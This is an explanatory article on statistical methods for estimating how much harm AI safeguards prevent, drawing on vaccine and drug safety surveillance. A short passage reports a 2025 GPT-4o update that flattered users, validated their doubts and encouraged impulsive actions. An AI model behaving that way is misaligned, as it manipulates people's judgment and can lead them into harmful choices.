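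The exaggeration comes from selection, because trials stop early when luck has added to the real effect, while those with average luck continue and collect more data. The test's false positive rate is unaffected, so the conclusion that the safeguard works can be sound even when the estimated effect is too large. A developer who multiplies an early estimate of 86% by the number of harmful replies in all traffic will overstate how many the safeguard prevents. Statistical methods can correct the estimate for the stopping rule, and a report should give the corrected figure beside the raw one.

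### Continuous monitoring in vaccine safety

After a launch there may be no control arm, and the team wants to know quickly whether the harm has increased. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records from several large care organisations, has the same task after a new vaccine goes on sale. It checks the counts every week with the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT).

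The test compares c, the number of events so far, with μ, the number expected at the base rate. When c is larger than μ, the statistic is

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the count at the increased rate that fits it best, divided by its probability at the base rate. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is the logarithm of this ratio. Monitoring produces a signal when the LLR reaches a critical value, and ends without one when μ reaches a maximum chosen in advance.

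*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives an exact critical value of 3.29 for a maximum of 20 expected events, with no signal allowed before the third event. With this value, three events produce a signal if the number expected by then is at most about 0.42, ten if it is at most 3.9, and twenty if it is at most 10.6.

At a base rate of 5 per 100,000, a maximum of 20 expected events corresponds to 400,000 interactions. If a new model doubled the rate of harm, this test would detect the increase 94% of the time, after about 130,000 interactions on average. It would detect a 50% increase only 49% of the time. Raising the maximum to 100 expected events, or 2 million interactions, would increase that to 98%.

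Requiring at least three events before signaling prevents a single early case from setting off the alarm. It also permits a lower critical value, which makes the test more powerful. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six events. They point out that clinical trials are designed to limit the total sample, while speed matters most in surveillance because the public is already using the product. Speed also matters most for a model that has already reached all its users.

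In 2007 the Datalink began weekly monitoring of a vaccine that combines protection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in one injection. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports that after about 43,000 doses, researchers detected roughly twice the risk of fever-related seizures seen with two separate injections. They told the government's vaccine advisers in February 2008, who withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine. A later analysis of 83,107 children who received it and 376,354 who received separate injections put the relative risk at 1.98, with a 95% interval from 1.43 to 2.73. The increase amounts to 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses, so the original 43,000 doses would have caused about 18 extra seizures.

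Rarer harms produce much smaller counts. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* (2014) reported six cases of the bowel disorder within a week of vaccination, across 207,955 doses, against 0.72 expected. These counts give an LLR of 7.4, far above any of Kulldorff and Silva's critical values. For RotaTeq, the vaccine in the large trial described earlier, the Datalink had eight cases against 7.1 expected, which give an LLR of only 0.05.

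The test is reliable only if the expected number is accurate. In early trials of the system, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to a rise in recorded seizures over time, probably because data collection had improved. A chatbot's harm rate can likewise vary more from week to week than between models, so a signal may reflect a change in users or in the grader.

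One check is to monitor outcomes that the product cannot affect, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* does for a flu vaccine. If a crisis prompt appears to change the rate of errors in arithmetic homework, something else has changed too. When there is a control arm, a binomial version of MaxSPRT avoids the problem by testing how events divide between the arms.

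A signal is a reason to investigate. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 vaccine studies of this kind and found that two thirds did not follow up their signals with a more rigorous study. An AI developer can often pause a release within hours and investigate afterwards, so a false alarm is less disruptive.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the trial. In 95% of trials, every interval contains the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an analyst can therefore update the interval continuously and use the data to decide when to stop, without raising the false positive rate. Unlike a group-sequential design, a confidence sequence doesn't require planned looks at the data or a final sample size.

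Intervals that remain valid under repeated checks are wider than ordinary ones. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) presents a method whose intervals stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval twice as wide needs four times the data to match the ordinary width.

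For a trial with equal arms, one common version concludes that the safeguard has an effect when the difference between the arms' counts exceeds

√{(t + ρ) × ln[(t + ρ) / (0.0025 × ρ)]}

Here t is the total number of affected users, and ρ is set in advance and determines when the test is most sensitive. With ρ = 8 and t = 72, the threshold is about 25.8, so the treated arm can have at most 23 affected users, compared with 27 in the single-look test. To keep 80% power to detect a halving, the team would need to be ready to continue to about 130 affected users, although at least half of such trials would stop by about 85.

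For a rare harm, the group-sequential schedule with a maximum of 75 is therefore the better choice if the team can commit to its scheduled looks. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) also warns that confidence sequences can be overly conservative. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops a version with weaker assumptions about the data, but that version relies on a large-sample approximation, which is risky when an arm has only a few events.

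### Withholding a safeguard from the control arm

The argument for a control arm is strongest when nobody knows whether the safeguard helps. Users in the control arm then lose nothing of proven value, and they avoid any harm the safeguard causes. Doctors who prescribed the heart drugs before the trial believed they were protecting their patients. If a company gives an untested crisis prompt to everyone, a small harmful effect would reach every user, and the company might never detect it.

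The argument reverses when good evidence already shows that a safeguard works. In the earlier worked example with equal arms, about 24 preventable events occur in the control arm. That is serious harm if each event is a reply that gives self-harm instructions to someone in crisis. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who give consent and see a doctor, users in a product experiment often don't know they are in one.

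Once a safeguard is ready and takes almost no effort or money to switch on, withholding it from the control arm is hard to justify on the grounds that those users are no worse off than everyone was before the trial. The justification also depends on whether the result could change the company's decision. Users in the control arm bear a risk for no purpose if the company would keep the safeguard whatever the trial found, but they may help many others if it might replace the safeguard with a better one.

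Running a filter in shadow mode leaves all users without its protection during the test. Replaying old conversations avoids this problem, but it cannot show how people respond to the filter. Stopping a live trial early limits how long users in the trial go without the filter. According to MedPath's *ICH releases draft E20 guideline on adaptive clinical trial designs*, the draft guideline for drug trials describes early stopping for efficacy as an ethical advantage.

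Three designs ease the conflict further. The table gives the total traffic each needs for 80% power, relative to a trial with equal arms and a safeguard that halves the harm.

| Design | Traffic needed |
|---|---|
| Equal arms | 1 |
| Staggered rollout, with 25%, 50% and then 75% of users protected | 1.2 times |
| Holdout group of 10% | 3.5 times |
| Holdout group of 1% | 34 times |
| Two safeguards, which remove 50% and 60% of the harm | 15 times |

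In a staggered rollout, every user eventually gets the safeguard, and a random draw decides the order. The team compares protected and unprotected users within each stage, so that changes over time affect both groups alike. Stages in which nobody or everybody has the safeguard add nothing to this comparison. On average, staggering leaves half of traffic unprotected, the same share as a trial with equal arms. Its ethical advantage is greatest when the company would have released the safeguard gradually anyway, because randomising the order then withholds no extra protection. Each stage has to last long enough for the outcome to appear, which is difficult when that takes 28 days.

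After launch, a service can withhold the safeguard from a small holdout group of users. With a 1% holdout, about 16 preventable events occur instead of 24, but a small service would have to leave the same few people unprotected for a very long time. Rotating users through the group spreads the risk, though people who have already seen the safeguard may keep behaving differently after losing it.

Comparing two safeguards leaves nobody without protection. But the difference between them is smaller than the difference between either one and no safeguard, and both arms have fewer events. The comparison also cannot show how much harm either one prevents. This design suits testing whether a new version improves on a well-supported safeguard.

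### Published rollouts from 2025 and 2026

Developers seem to have published very few randomised rollouts of AI safeguards, and the closest example did not measure a rare harm. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India. When a user's message suggests danger, the chatbot replies with an answer written by experts. A language model answers other messages from medical guidelines. In an ongoing pilot, the partner organisations randomly assigned users to the new chatbot or the existing system, which does not use free-text answers from a language model.

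Over 14 days, users assigned to the new chatbot sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as the comparison group. This measures engagement with the whole chatbot rather than the effect of its safety routing. On test questions, the system failed to escalate 31 of 270 cases that needed care. Measuring rare failures would take a very large pilot. With 15,000 users per arm, a trial has 80% power to detect a halving of the harm rate only if the baseline rate is at least 3 in 1,000 users.

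Other developers release safeguards in stages without a randomised comparison. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system for AI agents in which each new policy first runs in shadow mode, then acts in a limited rollout before becoming active. If performance gets worse, the operators stop the rollout and restore the previous version. This process can reveal that a filter has suddenly started blocking ordinary requests, but it would seldom reveal an increase in a rare harm. If a harm occurs in 5 of every 100,000 interactions, 50,000 interactions would contain 2.5 events on average, and doubling the rate would add only 2.5 more.

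OpenAI has mostly published test results and before-and-after comparisons. For example, it reported that in tests of a 2026 feature that gives ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety concerns, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

A launch can expose users to a harm that nobody chose to monitor. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI launched the update after positive test results but had not tested specifically for this behaviour. Users noticed within days because the flattery was common, but a failure in one reply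 per 100,000 would have attracted much less attention.

### What to fix in advance

All these error rates assume that the team follows the rule it wrote before seeing the data. McPherson was already urging researchers in 1974 to put the number and timing of looks in the trial's protocol. For the crisis prompt, a protocol could contain the following:

- **Outcome:** the 28-day outcome defined earlier, with the grader's version and the procedure for human review.
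- **Smallest effect worth detecting:** a 50% reduction, with the reason why a smaller one would not justify keeping the prompt.
- **Looks:** after 25, 50 and 75 affected users, with a maximum duration of six months.
- **Decision rule:** the limits for benefit, harm and futility, and the name of the person or board that applies them.

The rule also has to cover a result that crosses no limit. On the schedule above, a trial that ends with 29 to 47 of the 75 affected users in the treated arm has shown neither benefit nor harm. If the company waits until then to decide what to do, it will probably choose the option it already preferred.

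Most sequential methods assume that data from an earlier look stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* addresses the case where health records change after a test has used them. A similar problem arises when a developer improves its grader halfway through a trial and relabels old replies, because an early count of 15 may become 18. The simplest way to prevent this is to keep the same grader until the trial ends.

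## Inferring prevented harm when no adequate trial exists

Many safeguards reach every user before anyone has run a trial large enough to measure their effect. In the logs, a reply that would have been harmful without the safeguard looks like any other harmless reply. The number of prevented harms must therefore always be estimated, by subtracting the number of harms observed with the safeguard from the number expected without it. The control arm of a randomised trial provides the expected number, but without a trial, that number has to come from another period, other users or an assumption.

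### Prevented fraction and number needed to treat

Suppose that N people have a safeguard, E of them would have come to harm without it, and O of them come to harm anyway. Two measures describe the benefit:

prevented fraction = (E − O) / E

number needed to treat = N / (E − O)

The prevented fraction is the share of expected harm that the safeguard removes. The number needed to treat is how many people must have the safeguard for it to prevent one harm.

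Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment, is an example. In a small share of patients it causes agranulocytosis, an almost complete loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. From 1990, American pharmacies could dispense it only to patients with a recent blood test. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) reports 12 deaths from agranulocytosis among the first 99,502 patients and estimates that there could have been 149 without the tests. By that estimate, the tests prevented 137 deaths. The prevented fraction is 137/149, or 92%, and the number needed to treat is 99,502/137, or about 726 patients.

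Like the absolute reduction, the number needed to treat depends on the base rate. A crisis prompt that halves a harm prevents one event per 40,000 interactions if the base rate is 5 per 100,000, and one per 200 interactions if the base rate is 1 per 100.

Chance adds little uncertainty to the clozapine estimate. The 95% interval for a count of 12 deaths runs from about 6 to 21, so the number of prevented deaths would lie between 128 and 143 if the estimate of 149 deaths without the tests were exact. That estimate is much less certain, because nobody observed those patients without the tests.

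### Spontaneous reports

Drug regulators learn of many new side effects through spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers, which can reveal harms too rare to appear in trials. In 1975 Finnish authorities described eight cases of agranulocytosis among about 2,000 clozapine patients, or 0.4%, and many countries then withdrew the drug. According to *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis*, the estimated risk outside Finland at the time was 0.027%.

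The reports could not establish how common the reaction was. Finnish patients may have been at higher risk, or doctors elsewhere may have missed or not reported most of their cases. Even the Finnish figures vary. A later analysis found ten cases among about 3,000 patients, while *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* gives 18 among 2,000.

A report database contains an unknown share of the cases and no count of the people who took the drug, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from it. Instead, they look for an unusual mix of reports. If 4% of the reports about one drug concern liver failure, compared with 1% for other drugs, they have a reason to investigate. Many reports also lack detail. A briefing document from the FDA (2024), the American drug regulator, describes a search for reports of low white-cell counts on clozapine, in which 61 of 79 reports contained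 too little information to judge whether doctors had done the recommended blood tests.

Without an adequate trial, evidence of harm from AI systems can come from user complaints, press reports and lawsuits. Complaints revealed within days that a GPT-4o update had made the model flatter users. But a fall in complaints after a safeguard launches is weak evidence that it works, mainly because people's willingness to report also changes, for instance after news coverage.

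### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts from the events. Researchers find people who suffered the harm (the cases), choose comparable people who did not (the controls), and look up how many in each group had the exposure under study. The result is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (exposed cases × unexposed controls) / (unexposed cases × exposed controls)

For a rare harm, the odds ratio from a case-control study is almost equal to the relative risk. The study cannot give the absolute risk on its own, because the researchers chose how many controls to include.

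*The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* (Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Finnish study that drew on a population of 14,037 clozapine users. The odds of agranulocytosis were 36 times as high during the first six months on clozapine as in people who had taken other antipsychotics for one to two years, and still 4.4 times as high after four and a half years.

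Suppose some chatbot users have an app version with a new filter and others have an older version without it. A team collects 200 harmful conversations and 800 harmless ones from the same weeks. The filter was active in 60 of the harmful conversations and 400 of the harmless ones. The odds ratio is (60 × 400)/(140 × 400), or 0.43, which suggests that the filter removes 57% of the harm, with a 95% interval from 40% to 69%. Finding 200 harmful conversations may still require searching millions. The design saves work when it is hard to tell whether a safeguard was active, for example because someone has to reconstruct which ones were running at the time.

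The main bias arises when risk influences who gets the safeguard. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) call this confounding by indication in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Doctors are more likely to prescribe antidepressants to people with severe depression, so suicidal thoughts can appear to be an effect of the drug. Similarly, if a company switches on a stricter filter for users who have mentioned suicide, the filter will be more common among the cases even if it works well. In the app example, people who update promptly may differ in other ways from those who don't.

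### Comparing periods within the same person

A self-controlled case series includes only people who had the event and tests whether their events cluster in the periods when they were exposed. Because the method compares each person with themselves, anything about them that stays constant, such as sex or a long-standing illness, cancels out.

In 2001 Elizabeth Miller and colleagues in Britain used this design to study whether the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine increased hospital admissions for a disorder in which the blood has too few platelets to clot properly. Admissions were 3.3 times as frequent in the six weeks after vaccination as at other times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 7.2. About one in every 22,300 doses was followed by an admission within six weeks, and the vaccine accounted for around two thirds of these admissions.

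To study the chatbot filter this way, the team would take users who received a harmful reply and note whether it came before or after they updated the app. Suppose 90 such users each spent six weeks on the old version and six on the new one. If 60 of the replies came before the update and 30 after, the estimated reduction is 50%, with an interval from 22% to 68%. The team needs no data on the millions of users who never received a harmful reply.

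The method cannot remove differences that change over time. A person's mental state may improve or worsen during the 12 weeks, and users who leave after a harmful reply never contribute a protected period. The choice of starting date can also bias the result. If a team compares the week before a user's first crisis prompt with the week after, even a useless prompt will seem to help, because it appears when the person is at their worst and many people would have improved anyway. The date of an app update is a better starting point because it depends less on the user's state.

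### Pooling trials that are too small

Sometimes several randomised trials exist, but each contains too few events. The FDA faced this problem with antidepressants for children and teenagers. It combined 24 trials with 4,582 participants, according to HealthDay's *Antidepressants May Be Tied to Modest Suicide Risk in Children*. Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin published the analysis in 2006 as *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*.

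About 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with about 2% on placebo. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 1,140 patients per arm, but the average trial had only about 190 patients in total. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* adds that such trials usually exclude acutely suicidal people, which further reduces the number of events. Only one of the trials had a statistically significant result, with a risk ratio interval of 1.02 to 20.9. Across all the trials, the risk ratio was 1.95, with an interval of 1.28 to 2.98. That is one to three additional cases per 100 patients treated, according to FDAnews' *Antidepressants May Increase Suicide Risk in Children, Says Article*.

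Nobody in the trials died by suicide, so the analysis measured a surrogate outcome. Slawson notes that the drugs' overall effect on deaths remained uncertain. Two of the drugs, nefazodone and bupropion, had no recorded events, but the trials were small, so this is little evidence that they are safer. The FDA had already required its strongest type of warning in October 2004.

Researchers have to compare the arms within each trial before combining the results. Adding up all the treated patients and all the controls, which Hammad, Davis and Afsar call crude pooling, can reverse the effect. For example, a safeguard that halves the harm in trials on two products could appear to increase it if the companies divided their users between the arms in different proportions.

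| Trial | Events with the safeguard | Events without it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 180 among 90,000 users | 40 among 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Office assistant | 2 among 10,000 users | 36 among 90,000 | 0.5 |
| Crude total | 182 among 100,000 users | 76 among 100,000 | 2.4 |

The safeguard appears to more than double the harm because most of the protected users were on the riskier product. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids it by weighting each trial separately:

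relative risk = Σ(a × n₀/n) / Σ(b × n₁/n)

In each trial, a and b are the numbers of events with and without the safeguard, n₁ and n₀ are the corresponding numbers of users, and n is the total number of users. For the two products, the ratio is 19.8/39.6, or 0.5.

When one arm of a trial has no events, the ratio is zero or infinite. A common correction adds half an event to every cell of the trial's table. With equal arms, this pulls the result towards no effect. For example, zero events against four becomes 0.5 against 4.5, a reduction of 89% instead of 100%. With unequal arms, the correction can create an apparent effect even when neither arm has any events. Suppose a trial has 1,000 protected users, 200 unprotected users and no events. The corrected rates are 0.5 in 1,001 and 0.5 in 201, an apparent reduction of 80%. If a team combined ten such trials in the usual way, weighting each by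 its precision, the p-value would be about 0.01.

The Mantel-Haenszel formula needs no correction as long as each arm has at least one event across all the trials. Trials without any events drop out of the formula because they contain no information about the ratio. Four of the 24 antidepressant trials had no events, and Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin left them out of the risk-ratio analysis. Such trials do contain information about the absolute risk, and leaving them out would make it look too high.

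### Blood monitoring for clozapine

Like many AI safeguards, clozapine monitoring applied to everyone at once and targeted a rare harm. The argument that it saved lives starts with a drop in the share of agranulocytosis cases that were fatal. According to the FDA's briefing, this share was 35% of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, before monitoring was widespread, and 3% of 585 cases by August 1997, when patients had weekly tests.

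The registry data are also what we would expect if monitoring worked. Milder falls in white-cell counts were about as common as in research before the drug went on sale (2.95% of patients against 2.8%), but only 0.38% of patients developed agranulocytosis, when earlier studies had suggested 1% to 2%. Honigfeld and colleagues conclude that doctors were stopping the drug in time. The manufacturer funded the study, and four of its five authors had worked there.

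The fall in the fatality rate from 35% to 3% probably exaggerates the benefit. Weekly tests detect cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which raises the number of known cases but not the number of deaths. If the 40 deaths behind the 35% figure had come from about 1,300 cases, most of them undetected, the true fatality rate would already have been 3%.

Silva, Legge and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias*, regard monitoring as highly effective but report findings that complicate the case for it. A meta-analysis found that agranulocytosis was no rarer after mandatory monitoring began in 1990 than before. This suggests that the tests did not stop milder cases from progressing, though they could still have saved lives by getting patients treated sooner. Treatment has also improved, and about 5% of people with this kind of drug reaction now die. In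 life-threatening cases, the white-cell count falls to almost zero within 2 to 15 days, so a monthly test would usually miss the fall.

The estimate of prevented deaths depends heavily on which of these findings one accepts. Honigfeld and colleagues assumed that 1% of patients would have developed agranulocytosis. They cite a fatality rate of about 20% for agranulocytosis caused by a different drug, the antidepressant mianserin. That rate would give 199 expected deaths, but their estimate of 149 implies a rate of 15%. The table applies other assumptions to the same 99,502 patients and 12 deaths.

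| Assumed risk of agranulocytosis | Assumed share of cases that are fatal | Expected deaths | Deaths prevented | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35%, as before monitoring | 348 | 336 | 296 |
| 1% | 15%, as the published estimate implies | 149 | 137 | 726 |
| 0.38%, as observed | 35% | 134 | 122 | 820 |
| 0.38% | 5%, as with modern treatment | 19 | 7 | 14,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for the early 1990s, since the 5% partly reflects early detection. The prevented fraction still ranges from 37% to 97%, and adding patients to the registry would not have narrowed that range.

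Later studies have the same gap. The FDA (2024) and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed 6,488 veterans who started clozapine. They found one death definitely caused by severe loss of white cells and another to which it may have contributed. Nearly all the patients had some blood tests, so the study shows that deaths are rare with testing but not how many there would be without it. Taylor, Gee and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety of 12‐Weekly Monitoring of Neutrophil Count in Long‐Term Clozapine Patients*, found no agranulocytosis in 1,025 long-term patients tested only every 12 weeks, over 3,366 patient-years. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.9 per 1,000 patient-years. If 3% of cases were fatal, that rate would produce only about 0.1 deaths in a study of this size, so the study could not show whether the longer interval increases deaths.

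The effect of the mandatory programme also has to be distinguished from the effect of the blood tests. The FDA had not fully enforced the programme since 2015, and doctors went on testing, though less often than recommended. Two studies found medians of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month during the first six months of treatment, instead of about four. According to the agency's briefing, none of its additional studies could show how much the programme contributed to testing. Even if the tests prevented most deaths, the fraction prevented by the programme itself was unknown.

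The programme may also have caused harm by discouraging doctors from prescribing clozapine, which reduces suicidal behaviour. *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed* (de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui‐Furukori, 2026) estimates that treating 10,000 more patients in Japan could prevent 400 suicides and cause one death from agranulocytosis. This assumes that 5% of the patients would otherwise die by suicide and that clozapine prevents 80% of those deaths.

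Both assumptions are generous. In a randomised trial of 956 high-risk patients, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or needed hospital care for suicide risk within two years, compared with 32% on another antipsychotic. That is a relative reduction of 25%, although the outcome was not death. Among patients first followed later in their illness, the suicide rate was 1.8% rather than 5%. Using 25% and 1.8% lowers the estimate from 400 prevented suicides to 45, which is still far more than one. A registry of people who take the drug does not include suicides among those who never received it.

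In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's training for prescribers and pharmacists was unnecessary (Psychiatric News, 2024). The agency removed the whole programme on 13 June 2025. According to the FDA (2025), the risk remains and doctors should continue the blood tests, but the drug's labelling is enough to manage the risk. The agency also expects ending the programme to make treatment easier to get.

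### Cases on either side of a threshold

Clozapine patients must stop or interrupt treatment when their white-cell count falls below a set limit. Patients just above and just below the limit are similar, and which side they fall on is partly due to chance. An AI filter that acts above a certain score allows the same kind of comparison, called a regression discontinuity design.

Suppose a chatbot displays a crisis prompt when a conversation's risk score reaches 0.80. A harmful reply later appears in 60 of the 20,000 conversations that score from 0.78 to just under 0.80, and in 27 of the 18,000 that score from 0.80 to 0.82. The rate is 0.30% below the threshold and 0.15% above it, a reduction of 50% (95% interval 21% to 68%). The groups can be fairly small because harm is much more common near the threshold than in ordinary traffic.

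This simple comparison ignores that risk rises with the score. If the conversations above the threshold would have had a harm rate of 0.33% without the prompt, the true reduction is 55%. Analysts usually allow for this by fitting a line to the harm rates on each side of the threshold and measuring the gap between the lines at that point. That roughly doubles the standard error, and in this example the interval would no longer rule out zero effect. A wider range of scores adds events but also brings in conversations that are less alike.

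The main bias in comparing conversations just above and just below a filter's threshold arises when users can control which side they fall on. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may reword a request until it passes the filter, so the group just below the threshold contains more people determined to get them. A pile-up of conversations just below the threshold is a warning sign. The comparison also fails if another safeguard switches on at the same score, or if the grader that counts harmful replies uses the filter's score.

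The result applies only near the threshold. If most harmful replies occur in conversations that score above 0.95, the comparison provides no direct evidence about them. A developer can get stronger evidence by choosing the threshold at random for each user, say between 0.75 and 0.85. This is a small randomised trial that withholds the prompt only from conversations whose need for it was uncertain.

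### Interrupted time series

When a safeguard reaches everyone on the same day, the remaining comparison is between the periods before and after. A plain before-and-after comparison attributes any existing trend to the safeguard. An interrupted time series estimates the trend first, then tests whether the rate departs from it:

rate = a + b × t + c × after + d × s

Here t is time in months, "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, and s is the number of months since the launch. The coefficient b is the trend before the launch, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. A filter that blocks harmful replies should produce a jump, while a policy that changes people's habits may change only the slope.

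*Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the end of the American programme, using the health records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. It set the break at March 2025, just after the FDA announced that it no longer expected doctors and pharmacies to take part. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions had been stable and did not jump in March, but it then rose by about 0.8 per 10,000 person-months each month, reaching 26 by April 2026.

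But the average number of new clozapine patients fell from 154 a month to 140. The rate rose because the denominator fell faster, by about 40% judging from the published averages. If the people who dropped out of the records were the least likely to start clozapine, the rate would have risen even without any change in prescribing. Preusch and colleagues acknowledge that other changes in the same period may have contributed. An AI developer can run into the same problem if occasional users leave and those who remain are at higher risk.

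Comparing harm before and after a safeguard's launch is imprecise when the harm is rare. Suppose a service produces five harmful replies a week and a new filter halves that rate. The counts would be about 60 in the 12 weeks before launch and 30 in the 12 weeks after, a difference of 3.2 standard errors if the underlying rate was otherwise constant. Estimating a separate trend for each period roughly doubles the standard error, so the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

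A control series makes the conclusion more credible. If the filter launches in English first, the team can use harmful replies in other languages as the control, to estimate the effect of anything else that changed that month. The team then subtracts the change in the other languages from the change in English.

Time trends can support opposing conclusions even when the data cover a whole country. Some researchers argued that the 2004 antidepressant warning reduced prescriptions and so led to more suicides among young people. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, dispute this and defend the warning. National totals alone cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment.

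### Other changes that look like an effect

Several things can change at about the same time as a launch. Each row of the table describes a filter and one such change.

| What else changed | Apparent effect | True effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a new model that gives half as many harmful replies | 50% less harm | None |
| High-risk users fall from 20% to 10% of traffic (harm rates of 20 per 100,000 for them and 1 for others) | 40% less harm | None |
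| A new button triples the share of harmful replies that users report | 50% more reports | 50% less harm |
| A quarter of the people whom the filter stops get the same harmful reply from another service | 60% less harm | 45% less harm |

A developer can check for the first three using its own data. It can replay the same conversations through the old and new models, without the filter, to see how much of the fall came from the new model. It can calculate the harm rate separately for high-risk and other users, which removes the effect of a change in their shares. It can also have the same grader label random samples from before and after the launch, so the comparison doesn't rely on user reports.

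Displacement to other services is harder to detect because the harm no longer appears in the developer's logs, and it can add more harm than the safeguard prevents. Suppose 10,000 people at risk use a chatbot and 50 of them receive a harmful reply each month. A new safeguard halves the risk for those who stay, but a fifth of them find it intrusive and move to a service where the monthly risk is 2%. Harmful replies fall to 20 among the 8,000 who stay, and the developer records a 60% reduction. The 2,000 who left receive 40, so the total rises from 50 to 60.

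A randomised trial that counts only events on the developer's own service also misses harm to people who have moved to other chatbots. A fall in the number of at-risk users after the safeguard's launch is a warning sign, though some may have left because they recovered. The developer can survey a random sample of people who used the service before the launch, including those who have since left, and ask which other chatbots they use. The people who were harmed most are likely to be among those who don't answer.
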